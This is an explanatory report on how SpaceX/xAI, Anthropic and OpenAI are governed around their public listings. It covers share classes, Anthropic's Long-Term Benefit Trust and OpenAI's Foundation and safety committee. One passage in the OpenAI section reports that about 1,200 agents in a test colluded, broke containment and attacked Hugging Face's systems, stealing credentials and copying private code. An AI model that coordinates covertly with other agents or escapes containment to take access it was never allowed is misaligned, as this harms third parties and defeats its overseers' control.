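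Studies covering longer periods are less favourable to dual-class companies. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compared American dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly at the IPO, but over roughly six to nine years that premium disappeared or became a discount. In *Sticking around Too Long?*, Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern and showed that older dual-class companies also fell behind on profit margins, innovation and output per worker.

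In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared companies where some shares carry extra votes indefinitely with companies that had set an end date for the extra votes, known as a sunset. Seven or more years after listing, the companies without a sunset traded at a large discount to those with one.

The gap between a founder's votes and the founder's stake also seems to matter. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie reported in 2009 that as the gap widens, chief executives earn more, acquisitions destroy more value, and investors put a lower value on the company's cash. Musk's gap is fairly modest for now, with 82% of the votes and 46% of the stock. If he sold shares until he had half of the votes, he would own 12% of the stock, or 2% without the restricted shares.

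It's unclear how far these averages apply to SpaceX. Founders who can demand extra votes tend to run companies that investors already favor, which may explain the early premium and part of its later decline. SpaceX was 24 years old when it listed, about twice the typical age of a technology company at its IPO, while xAI was three, so a study of ageing companies could treat SpaceX as either old or young.

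All these studies measure success by share prices, profits or innovation, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in AI safety. If a founder used his control to delay a dangerous model and lost customers as a result, the decision would count as a failure of governance by these measures.

### Protection for good decisions and bad ones

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani gave the best-known defence of founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that founders sometimes see value in a plan that they cannot prove to others. If investors can dismiss a founder halfway through, the founder will not start the plan, or will abandon it after a few bad quarters. SpaceX is a good example, since few fund managers in 2002 would have voted to spend years trying to land and reuse rockets.

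Safety work has some of the same features. Its costs appear immediately, but its benefit is preventing accidents, which quarterly reports can't show. A developer that held back its best model for six months would risk a campaign by an activist fund to replace its directors if it had ordinary shares, but not if its founder controlled it.

Investors have mostly opposed this reasoning. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, wrote to SpaceX on 9 June, three days before trading began. CII (2026) called one share, one vote a "bedrock principle" and argued that a single class of voting stock keeps a board accountable to all shareholders. It has long asked companies that insist on unequal votes to adopt a sunset provision that ends them within seven years, but SpaceX has no sunset provision of any length.

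In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that the best person to run a company at its IPO may not remain the best, because technology changes and people age, yet a permanent dual-class structure can keep that person in control. Sumner Redstone, for example, still controlled Viacom and CBS in his nineties, while relatives and executives fought in court over whether he was mentally competent.

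The investors' case doesn't fully carry over to AI safety, because ordinary shareholders would mostly use their votes to raise the share price. If a developer's founder is more cautious than the market, giving shareholders control could make the company less safe. But their votes would also let them remove a leader who has become reckless, which they might do after an accident that cost them a lot of money. SpaceX has given up that check, probably for as long as Musk lives.

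Whether founder control protects safety therefore depends on the founder and on whether anything else commits him to safety. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, and he may act on those warnings. But he let xAI's public benefit status lapse, and his largest awards pay out for market value, a Mars colony and computing in space. SpaceX's filings contain very little evidence that he would choose caution when it was expensive. Anthropic may skip the same Nasdaq rules, but its founders share power with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

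## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares trade?

Two small groups control Anthropic, and members of the public cannot join either by buying shares. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a majority of the vote on almost everything else that goes to shareholders, including the choice of the other three directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together as if they were shares of the same vote. The founders' majority has no effect on the Trust's choice of directors, and the Trust has no vote on other matters.

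The co-founders are Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of stock. Classes A and N are ordinary ownership shares, with identical claims on the company's profits. The other three carry votes but no financial claim on the company.

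| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | What it does not decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote a share on general matters, including three directors | The Trust's four directors |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Directors and general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | General matters |
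| F | The Founder LLC, a company the co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including three directors | The Trust's four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | Everything else |

Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote no matter how many exist, so issuing more dilutes the voting power of existing Class A holders but not that of the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

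Class N shares become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon's shares would gain votes only after Amazon sold them. Anthropic's public benefit fund received another 846.8 million of the Class N shares, or roughly 5% of all the company's stock. Class N holders still have some legal protection, because Delaware law usually gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter change that would harm its rights.

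### Three votes

Jay Kreps, a director whom the Trust had chosen, resigned in May 2026. The trustees alone fill seats like his, by voting their single Class T share. Neither the founders nor an investor who owned every Class A share on the market could influence the choice. The founders cannot remove the new director either, because that power generally belongs to the Trust.

Classes A and F vote together to elect the other three directors. The founders start with 50.1% of those votes, so they can outvote all other investors combined. A fund with 10% of the Class A shares would have 10% of the remaining 49.9%, or 4.99% of the total. If Amazon and Google hold only Class N, there are roughly 12 billion Class A shares, and the fund's stake would cost about $100 billion at the offer price.

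The founders also own Class A stock, about 240 million shares each by Lichtenberg's account. Together they hold 1.68 billion shares, or 14% of the class on the same assumption. That adds 7 percentage points to their share of the vote, bringing it to about 57%. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The founders don't need these extra votes as long as they agree with each other.

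A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If no majority forms, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose a shareholder proposes an outside audit of the company's safety work. Three founders support it, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60% of the Class A votes are in favour. The Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes with 60%. This is in effect one share, one vote, so the fund with 10% of Class A has 10% of the total vote instead of 4.99%, and it might decide the result. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, though founders who disagreed would probably vote them on both sides.

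Deadlocks should be rare, because when all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, at least four must agree. An even split becomes possible if one of them abstains or leaves.

### How long the founders' majority lasts

The Class F share goes away once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. Until then, the founders keep 50.1% of the vote even as some of them leave. With three left, any two would form a majority, so two people could decide every general vote at a company worth $1.5 trillion.

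The founders also keep their majority when they sell or give away stock. Each can part with 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F, and each has pledged to give away 80%. If all seven kept only 2% of their shares, they would together own about 34 million, or 0.2% of the company, worth $2.8 billion at the offer price. The comparable minimum for Elon Musk at SpaceX is about 2% of the company, in shares he fully owns.

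In other respects the founders' control is weaker than Musk's. No single founder has it, and it ends when too few of the original seven are left, whereas Musk can leave his ten-vote shares to his heirs. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report from September, described the plan as spreading power beyond the chief executive to a close-knit group. The benefit depends on whether the seven would ever vote against each other. They have stayed together for more than five years, which is good for the company's stability but doesn't suggest they check one another much.

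According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, the board will divide into three groups of similar size once Class F is gone, each serving a three-year term. Companies used to adopt staggered terms like these to slow hostile takeovers. With seven directors in groups of two, two and three, a buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace four of them. This assumes the Trust no longer chooses any directors, because while it does, a buyer could win at most three seats.

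### What each side can stop

The founders and the Trust's four directors can block each other on the largest decisions. Under Delaware law, a merger or a charter change normally needs approval from the board and then from a shareholder majority. Either group could therefore stop a sale to Microsoft, for example, or a move to drop Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). xAI gave up its equivalent status without announcing it, but Anthropic would have to put the question to shareholders in a public document.

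Management makes product decisions under the board's supervision, and shareholders don't vote on them. According to Popular AI, the S-1 explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so they can influence a model's release only by giving advice and choosing directors.

The board can, however, dismiss the chief executive. This is Anthropic's biggest difference from SpaceX, where Musk can be removed only with his own votes. If the Trust's four directors voted to remove Dario Amodei as chief executive, the founders could not replace those directors to reverse the decision. Amodei would keep his board seat and his vote in the LLC.

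That protection depends on the Trust keeping its seats full, which it has not always done.

### The Trust since 2023

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust's power over the board would grow. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Each step would come after a set time or when the company had raised a certain amount of money.

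The trustees also gained the right to advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pre-IPO charter's list included transfers of a sufficiently capable model and of most of the company's shares. Notice is weaker than a veto, but trustees who receive it can talk to the directors the Trust elected, who can vote against the plan or ask the board to delay it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to block important decisions. That is accurate only if those directors cooperate, and trustees can't simply give them orders because directors owe their duties to the company.

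The Trust made its first appointment in 2024, choosing Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent. It later chose Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Outsiders had some trouble keeping track of the Trust's choices. Anthropic didn't mention who had chosen Liddell when it announced his appointment, and loops worked out by elimination that it was the Trust.

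When Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust were now a majority of the board, which had grown to seven seats. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed the record shortly before the IPO and answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elects most of the board.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries against source documents, dates the final phase of the schedule to November 2024. If that date is right, the Trust took 17 months to use its full power. It lost its board majority within weeks, when Kreps resigned in May. Three of the six remaining directors were the Trust's, and under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

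By 7 October the Trust had still not replaced Kreps, and three weeks later KSL's account of the S-1 named the same three Trust appointees. The cover of the S-1 promises the Trust a majority of the *authorized* members of the board, meaning a majority of the seats, filled or not. With one seat empty, the board could tie, and a tied vote would not overrule the chief executive. The trustees could have prevented this by making an appointment.

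### Who can overrule the Trust

The trustees choose their own successors and answer to no voters, so Anthropic included a way to override them in case they go wrong. How far that power extends has been the main dispute about the Trust since 2024. That year, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. The post did not show that they could do this easily, because Anthropic had not published the terms.

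Longterm Wiki reports that until November 2025, stockholders could amend the Trust's provisions with 75% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares and non-voting stock. They could also do so with separate majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, which outside investors held. The general threshold then rose to 85%.

An 85% vote is hard to win because holders with just over 15% of the votes between them can block it. The difficulty also depends on who holds the votes. Amazon and Google, two of the largest owners, had mostly non-voting stock, so the remaining investors, employees and founders made up the 85%, which no one group could have reached alone.

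In September 2026 Anthropic amended its charter to prepare for the IPO. loops read the new version and found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the Trust. The charter allowed the Class T stock to turn into ordinary shares, but only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. loops presumed the mechanism for dissolving the Trust was in the trust agreement, which was private. A second private document, a voting agreement, might also have limited whom the Trust could appoint.

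This guess is consistent with Delaware law, which gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that takes away its powers. The trustees could therefore normally veto an amendment ending the Trust's powers. An override works only if the founding documents provided for it in advance, for example by making those powers end when certain other people vote to end them.

Since the IPO, the founders and employees appear to control Anthropic together. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders, "with the employees," can overrule the Trust. Other descriptions of Class E, the employees' stock, fit this. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) called it a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI described its votes as covering specified protections. On this reading, neither the founders nor the employees can weaken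 the Trust without the other group's agreement.

The strength of this safeguard depends partly on how large an employee majority the override requires and partly on when anyone would try to use it. Founders and staff would probably use the override against the Trust only after its directors had done something drastic, such as stopping a model release that the company badly needed or dismissing Dario Amodei.

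OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. When Altman returned, most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. OpenAI's staff had no vote, but in a revolt of that size at Anthropic, employees could combine their votes with the founders' to lawfully take away the Trust's power.

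Anthropic's arrangement would still be sturdier than OpenAI's was in one way. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so the people under pressure were also negotiating over their replacements. At Anthropic, an exhausted director can resign and the Trust can appoint another with the same views. The founders would have to persuade the staff to use the formal override, which would take longer than a weekend of phone calls and happen in public now that the company has listed.

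There is a good case for giving staff this role, because employees know more than investors do about what a model can do, and many at Anthropic joined because of its mission. A safety-minded workforce could refuse to help founders who had become reckless. But employees' wealth is tied to the share price, and when a chief executive is fired, staff tend to side with the person who hired them.

### Are the trustees the right people?

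Four of the Trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic filed its S-1, according to Lichtenberg.

| Trustee | Background |
| --- | --- |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help manage GiveWell, which rates charities |
| Richard Fontaine | Security specialist who leads a think tank, the Center for a New American Security |
| Ben Bernanke | Chaired the US Federal Reserve |
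| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security |

Bernanke joined the trust in the summer of 2026 and Stubbs in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Half of the trustees had therefore served for less than six months when Anthropic's shares began trading.

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The trustees' backgrounds support his view. The S-1 cover lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are supposed to have expertise, before national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four current trustees built a career in AI safety research. The first group of trustees, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models from human feedback, but he left in 2024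 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

The Trust's appointments to the board follow the same pattern. Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Kreps have all run or helped run large organisations, and none is an AI safety specialist. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left the board when Kreps joined in 2024. Narasimhan and Liddell now form the board's safety and risk committee.

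A trustee's job is to pick good directors, though, and a board of AI researchers might be worse at standing up to a famous founder. Narasimhan has spent years at a company that cannot sell a drug until it has shown regulators the safety data, so his experience is closer to the problem of releasing a dangerous model than most executives' is. Hastings ran a listed company for two decades and doesn't need the director's fees. They may not be able to tell whether the safety evidence that managers show them is any good. They can hire experts to judge it, but they need to know when to do so.

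The trustees' independence from the company also has limits. They have no financial stake, which rules out the most obvious conflict of interest. But they serve one-year terms, and Anthropic has said that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic," which probably makes hostile successors unlikely. This doesn't prove that the trustees are pliant, but they would be easier to trust if a critic couldn't be removed simply by not renewing a one-year term.

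There is little evidence that the Trust uses its influence, partly because it does its main work in private. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Trustees reportedly urged Anthropic to limit the release of a model with strong hacking abilities. If so, this is better evidence than the appointments, since it involved a particular product and a commercial cost. But managers accepted the advice, and outsiders cannot tell whether they would have limited the release anyway. The Trust has not publicly opposed the founders on anything they strongly wanted.

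The 2024 claim that the Trust is powerless is now partly wrong, because the Trust got its seats on the board, and four of seven directors is a great deal of legal power. The related concern that the written powers at an AI company may not match the real ones is still valid, and the vacancy the Trust left open for months in 2026 is a reason to take it seriously.

### What the IPO changed

In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes, which its leaders had not had before. By late September, Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

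| Power | Shortly before the IPO | Since the IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General votes | No special votes for founders | Founder LLC has 50.1% until fewer than three founders remain |
| Directors outside the Trust's control | Common shareholders chose two, preferred investors chose one | Classes A and F choose all three, so the founders do |
| Directors chosen by the Trust | Four of seven | Four of seven |
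| Changing the Trust against its will | A very large majority of stockholders, reported as 85% | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Outside investors lost the most control. Their preferred stock had elected a director, Yasmin Razavi, and older versions of the charter required either her consent or a vote of 61% of the directors to approve certain matters. Shareholders now fill that seat by general vote, which the founders win. Investors whose votes were needed for any 85% majority against the Trust now appear to have no part in the decision. The shareholders agreed to this, presumably because they thought the founders were worth more than the votes, or because an IPO at $1.5 trillion made the loss easy to accept.

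The Trust gained no formal powers in the IPO and kept its four board seats, but it is now safer from investors and more exposed to the founders. A group of funds unhappy with the cost of safety work can no longer buy or persuade its way to a majority that would abolish the Trust. The founders used to need outside investors to reach the 85% required to abolish it, and now they apparently need only their own staff. They are also guaranteed a bloc of three directors, so they can win a board vote by persuading one Trust appointee.

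The listing also made changes harder to hide. Kreps announced his resignation in a LinkedIn post, but Anthropic must now file a Form 8-K when a director leaves, when it amends its charter, or when it materially reduces shareholders' rights. Trustees are neither directors nor executives of Anthropic, so the rule on departures does not clearly cover a trustee who resigns in protest.

The founders' majority will end when they leave, but the Class T share has no expiry date. KSL notes that even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired that share, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The Trust's four directors would then face no founder majority in the general vote, and public shareholders would elect the other three. Whoever chooses the trustees over the next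 decade or two, currently the trustees themselves, may therefore matter more than anyone who votes at the company's annual meetings.

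## What would a listing change at OpenAI?

A nonprofit chooses all of OpenAI's directors, while Anthropic's trustees choose four of seven. No OpenAI founder holds a special share like the one that gives Anthropic's co-founders their majority. On paper, these arrangements are the strongest mission constraint at any of the three companies. But companies usually adopt a new charter when they go public, and OpenAI has not published one.

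### Why OpenAI is still private

By early December 2026, OpenAI had neither published an S-1 nor announced a date for an IPO. In June it had said that some plans, which it did not name, were "likely easier as a private company." On 11 September, Sam Altman told Fortune that this was "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He ruled out a listing in 2026.

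Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reconstructed the episode. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, which included stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised there was no need to stop it. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

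An S-1 would almost certainly have to cover this, and OpenAI would be liable for even innocent mistakes in its account, so it had a legal as well as an ethical reason to wait.

Safety probably doesn't fully explain the postponement. In August, Sarah Friar had tied the date to the company's growth. OpenAI has collected only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it is seeking privately, and its operating losses are nearly 24 times Anthropic's, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Investors who hesitate to buy shares privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation may not pay more in an IPO.

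Slowing down may be easier for a private company. When OpenAI's Astra model approached what the company calls a critical level of hacking ability, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. A listed company could also pause, but its executives could not explain the decision to one large investor without explaining it to everyone, and the share price would probably fall as they explained it.

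### Ownership and control since October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, in the for-profit company. Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Employees and other investors own the rest.

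The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, called Class N, and not from its 26%. The holder of Class N alone appoints the company's directors, and can also remove them. (Anthropic uses the same letter for shares with almost no votes.)

Other shareholders' only power over the board is to remove directors. This takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites the company's charter. The Foundation picks the replacements, so a hostile campaign could remove individual directors but could not install its own.

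The company is a PBC with the same mission as the Foundation, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On safety and security, its charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary PBC balancing duty, which Anthropic's directors have and which applies to OpenAI's directors on other matters. The rule would make it harder for a hedge fund to sue the board for delaying a dangerous model.

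The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own rules would allow it. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board and this committee in September 2026 (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). Christiano wrote that he did not think OpenAI, or the industry as a whole, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

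### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, not to object, and each required a list of commitments in return.

The main text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its parties are the state and the nonprofit Foundation, so it does not directly bind the for-profit company. The company is instead bound by its charter and its contracts with the Foundation, which can also dismiss its directors. A listing would not end the memorandum, which has no expiry date and ends only if both parties agree in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

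In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments, but mentions no conditions on the Foundation's power to appoint directors. Under the California text, that power lasts "so long as" the Foundation holds its Class N stock, and the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up that stock.

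Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's list mentions a public offering or the dilution of the Foundation's stake. The memorandum does require the Foundation's written approval for the company to merge or sell most of its business. It also requires the Foundation to give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a material reduction in the rights of Class N.

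Selling new shares to the public without changing Class N would not seem to trigger that notice. Delaware's requirement is broader. OpenAI must tell the state in advance about "significant changes in corporate governance," which would probably include a new charter for a listed company.

The right to notice does not let California veto a change. To stop one, the state would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission or that OpenAI had broken the agreement. The 21-day notice period does not begin until the state has every material fact, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

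Three weeks' notice could still be too short. If OpenAI matched Anthropic's 24 days between S-1 and first trade, and gave notice on the day it published the S-1, the Foundation could consent three days before the first trade, when banks would already be taking orders. But senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, so the listing is unlikely to come as a complete surprise.

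In September, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record against the commitments. It listed few proven breaches and many things outsiders could not see, such as whether the company's audit and pay committees exist. The commitments also required a second director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. Christiano would meet that requirement if he stayed off the company's board.

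OpenAI was also due to publish its first annual report on progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm in that report that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive an IPO.

### A smaller stake for the Foundation

The Foundation's percentage stake falls whenever the company issues shares to someone else. If the $852 billion valuation of March 2026 included the $122 billion that OpenAI raised then, and the Foundation bought nothing, its stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. An IPO that sold $80 billion of new shares in a company worth $1.25 trillion would reduce it further, to about 20.9%.

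This would not affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which depends only on Class N shares, but it would slightly weaken its ability to protect them from removal. Removing a director takes two-thirds of the vote. If the Foundation held 26% and opposed a removal, 90% of the other shareholders' votes would have to favor it. If the Foundation held 20.9%, 84% would be enough.

In practice, Microsoft matters more. On the same assumptions, its stake would shrink to about 21.7%. Investors other than Microsoft and the Foundation would hold 57.4%, which is too little to remove a director if every share carries one vote. If the Foundation later sold all its ordinary shares, the other investors could remove a director without Microsoft.

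OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. It has not said whether its own 5% would be new shares, which would dilute every owner, or shares that the Foundation now holds. Before any IPO, the Foundation would own about 21.2% of OpenAI if the shares were new and 17.3% if they came from its own holding.

### Votes for Altman

Altman took no shares in the 2025 restructuring, and nothing public suggests that he has asked for special voting rights. Anthropic's founders had no such rights until two months before its IPO, so this could change late in the process.

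At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to approve any new stock that votes on the election of directors. As an exception, the company can issue Class B shares to pay for acquisitions, and authorise more of them, without the Foundation's approval. The memorandum does not set out what rights Class B shares carry.

The clause on election votes does not clearly cover shares that vote on everything except elections. Suppose OpenAI created a share for Altman with 50.1% of the vote on mergers, charter changes and the removal of directors. He could not choose a director, but he could block a merger, and with another 16.6% of the votes he could remove directors whom the Foundation had chosen. The Foundation would have to rely instead on its right to refuse charter changes that disproportionately harm the holder of Class N. It would have a good argument for using that right, but its board would have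 to want to do so.

Nasdaq bars listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes, so OpenAI would have to create a share like this before its IPO, and it would disclose the share in its S-1.

Altman may not need a founder's extra votes. Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company, the Foundation's appointment power mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a takeover bid from Elon Musk. A friendly nonprofit can protect a chief executive who has no stake in the company, much as extra votes protect a founder, but unlike those votes, it can turn against him, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

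### One set of directors, two boards

Nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the directors as largely deferring to Altman. In July 2026, OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected the appointments to the planned listing. Both banks are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles them on its website.

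A stock exchange would probably still accept these directors as independent. If OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion, Nasdaq's 5% test would disqualify them only if their companies paid OpenAI more than $1.5 billion a year.

Since the Foundation elects the whole board, OpenAI would almost certainly be a controlled company, exempt from Nasdaq's rule that a majority of directors be independent. But it promised two state attorneys general that it would have an independent majority, and that only independent directors would sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees. Putting a director like SpaceX's Gracias on the pay committee would break that promise, though OpenAI's own board decides who counts as independent.

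A listing would make it harder to serve as a director of both the company and the Foundation. Public shareholders could sue these directors over the company's commercial decisions, while it is mostly the attorneys general who can enforce their duty to the Foundation's mission. Shareholder lawsuits would be more frequent than official inquiries, so the directors would tend to worry more about shareholders.

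Which duty applies therefore depends on what counts as a safety question. A decision to delay a model that helps hackers plainly does, but signing a military contract or lobbying against an AI law might not. OpenAI has not published its definition, though the memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on the difference, given by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer.

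### Accounts, contracts and lawsuits

A prospectus would give the public OpenAI's audited accounts for the first time, along with its obligations to Microsoft. Under the October 2025 deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first, as Fortune (2025) reported.

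Safety researchers could be more interested in the exhibits, the contracts that a company files with its S-1. SEC rules generally require a company to file any significant contract with a major shareholder. This includes the agreement that lets the safety committee block the company's actions, because the Foundation is the other party. It also includes the warrant, a right to receive more shares, that OpenAI gave the Foundation without disclosing its size. Companies may black out some commercial terms, but an IPO would probably reveal how far the committee's power to block actions extends, which campaigners have asked about for a year without getting an answer. It might not reveal the September 2024 resolution that set out the committee's powers, since that belongs to the Foundation.

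The S-1 would also have to describe the serious lawsuits against OpenAI. These include claims that its protections for children are inadequate, one of them from Florida's attorney general. The verdict against Musk in May removed the suit that threatened OpenAI's structure.

OpenAI would need to describe its safety policies carefully in a prospectus, because it has two. The Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025, covers both the models OpenAI releases and those it uses only internally. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules, mostly covers released models. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first. OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks the narrower framework. If it told investors in a prospectus that it follows the broader one, and it didn't, they could also sue.

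Investors would also want to know about a promise in the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Delaware's list commits the company to using the Charter's principles, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, so it is not legally binding in the way the safety clause is. OpenAI has given little sign of how it now regards the commitment, and its lawyers would have to decide what to tell investors about the conditions under which it would give up its business.

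### Which terms a new charter could change

OpenAI had not amended its charter by September 2026. The documents make some of the most important terms much harder to change than others.

| Term | Where it is written | How it could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Foundation appoints every director | Charter and both states' terms | Only if the Foundation consents, after 21 days' notice to California |
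| Directors weigh only the mission on safety | Charter and both states' terms | Only if the Foundation consents, and the states could call it a breach |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Contract with the Foundation, and both states' terms | The two sides could amend the contract but must tell California |
| Most directors are independent | Both states' terms | The states would have to agree |
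| Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote | Charter | A new charter could drop or loosen it, with the Foundation's approval if it hurt Class N |
| The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company | Nowhere | It falls with each sale of new shares |

An IPO would rarely force the Foundation to give up any of these protections, but the company and its banks could ask it to, and most of the protections depend on the Foundation refusing.

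### Would the Foundation still be in charge?

On the optimistic reading, the Foundation would keep all its current powers after a listing, and the public would see more of how OpenAI is governed. OpenAI would have to report changes to its charter and board promptly, as Anthropic now does. Today outsiders depend on OpenAI's announcements and on two attorneys general who meet the company in private.

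There is some evidence that the powers are real. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said nobody had resisted. The delays partly contradict Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board also tried to do so by dismissing Altman in 2023, but the attempt failed within days.

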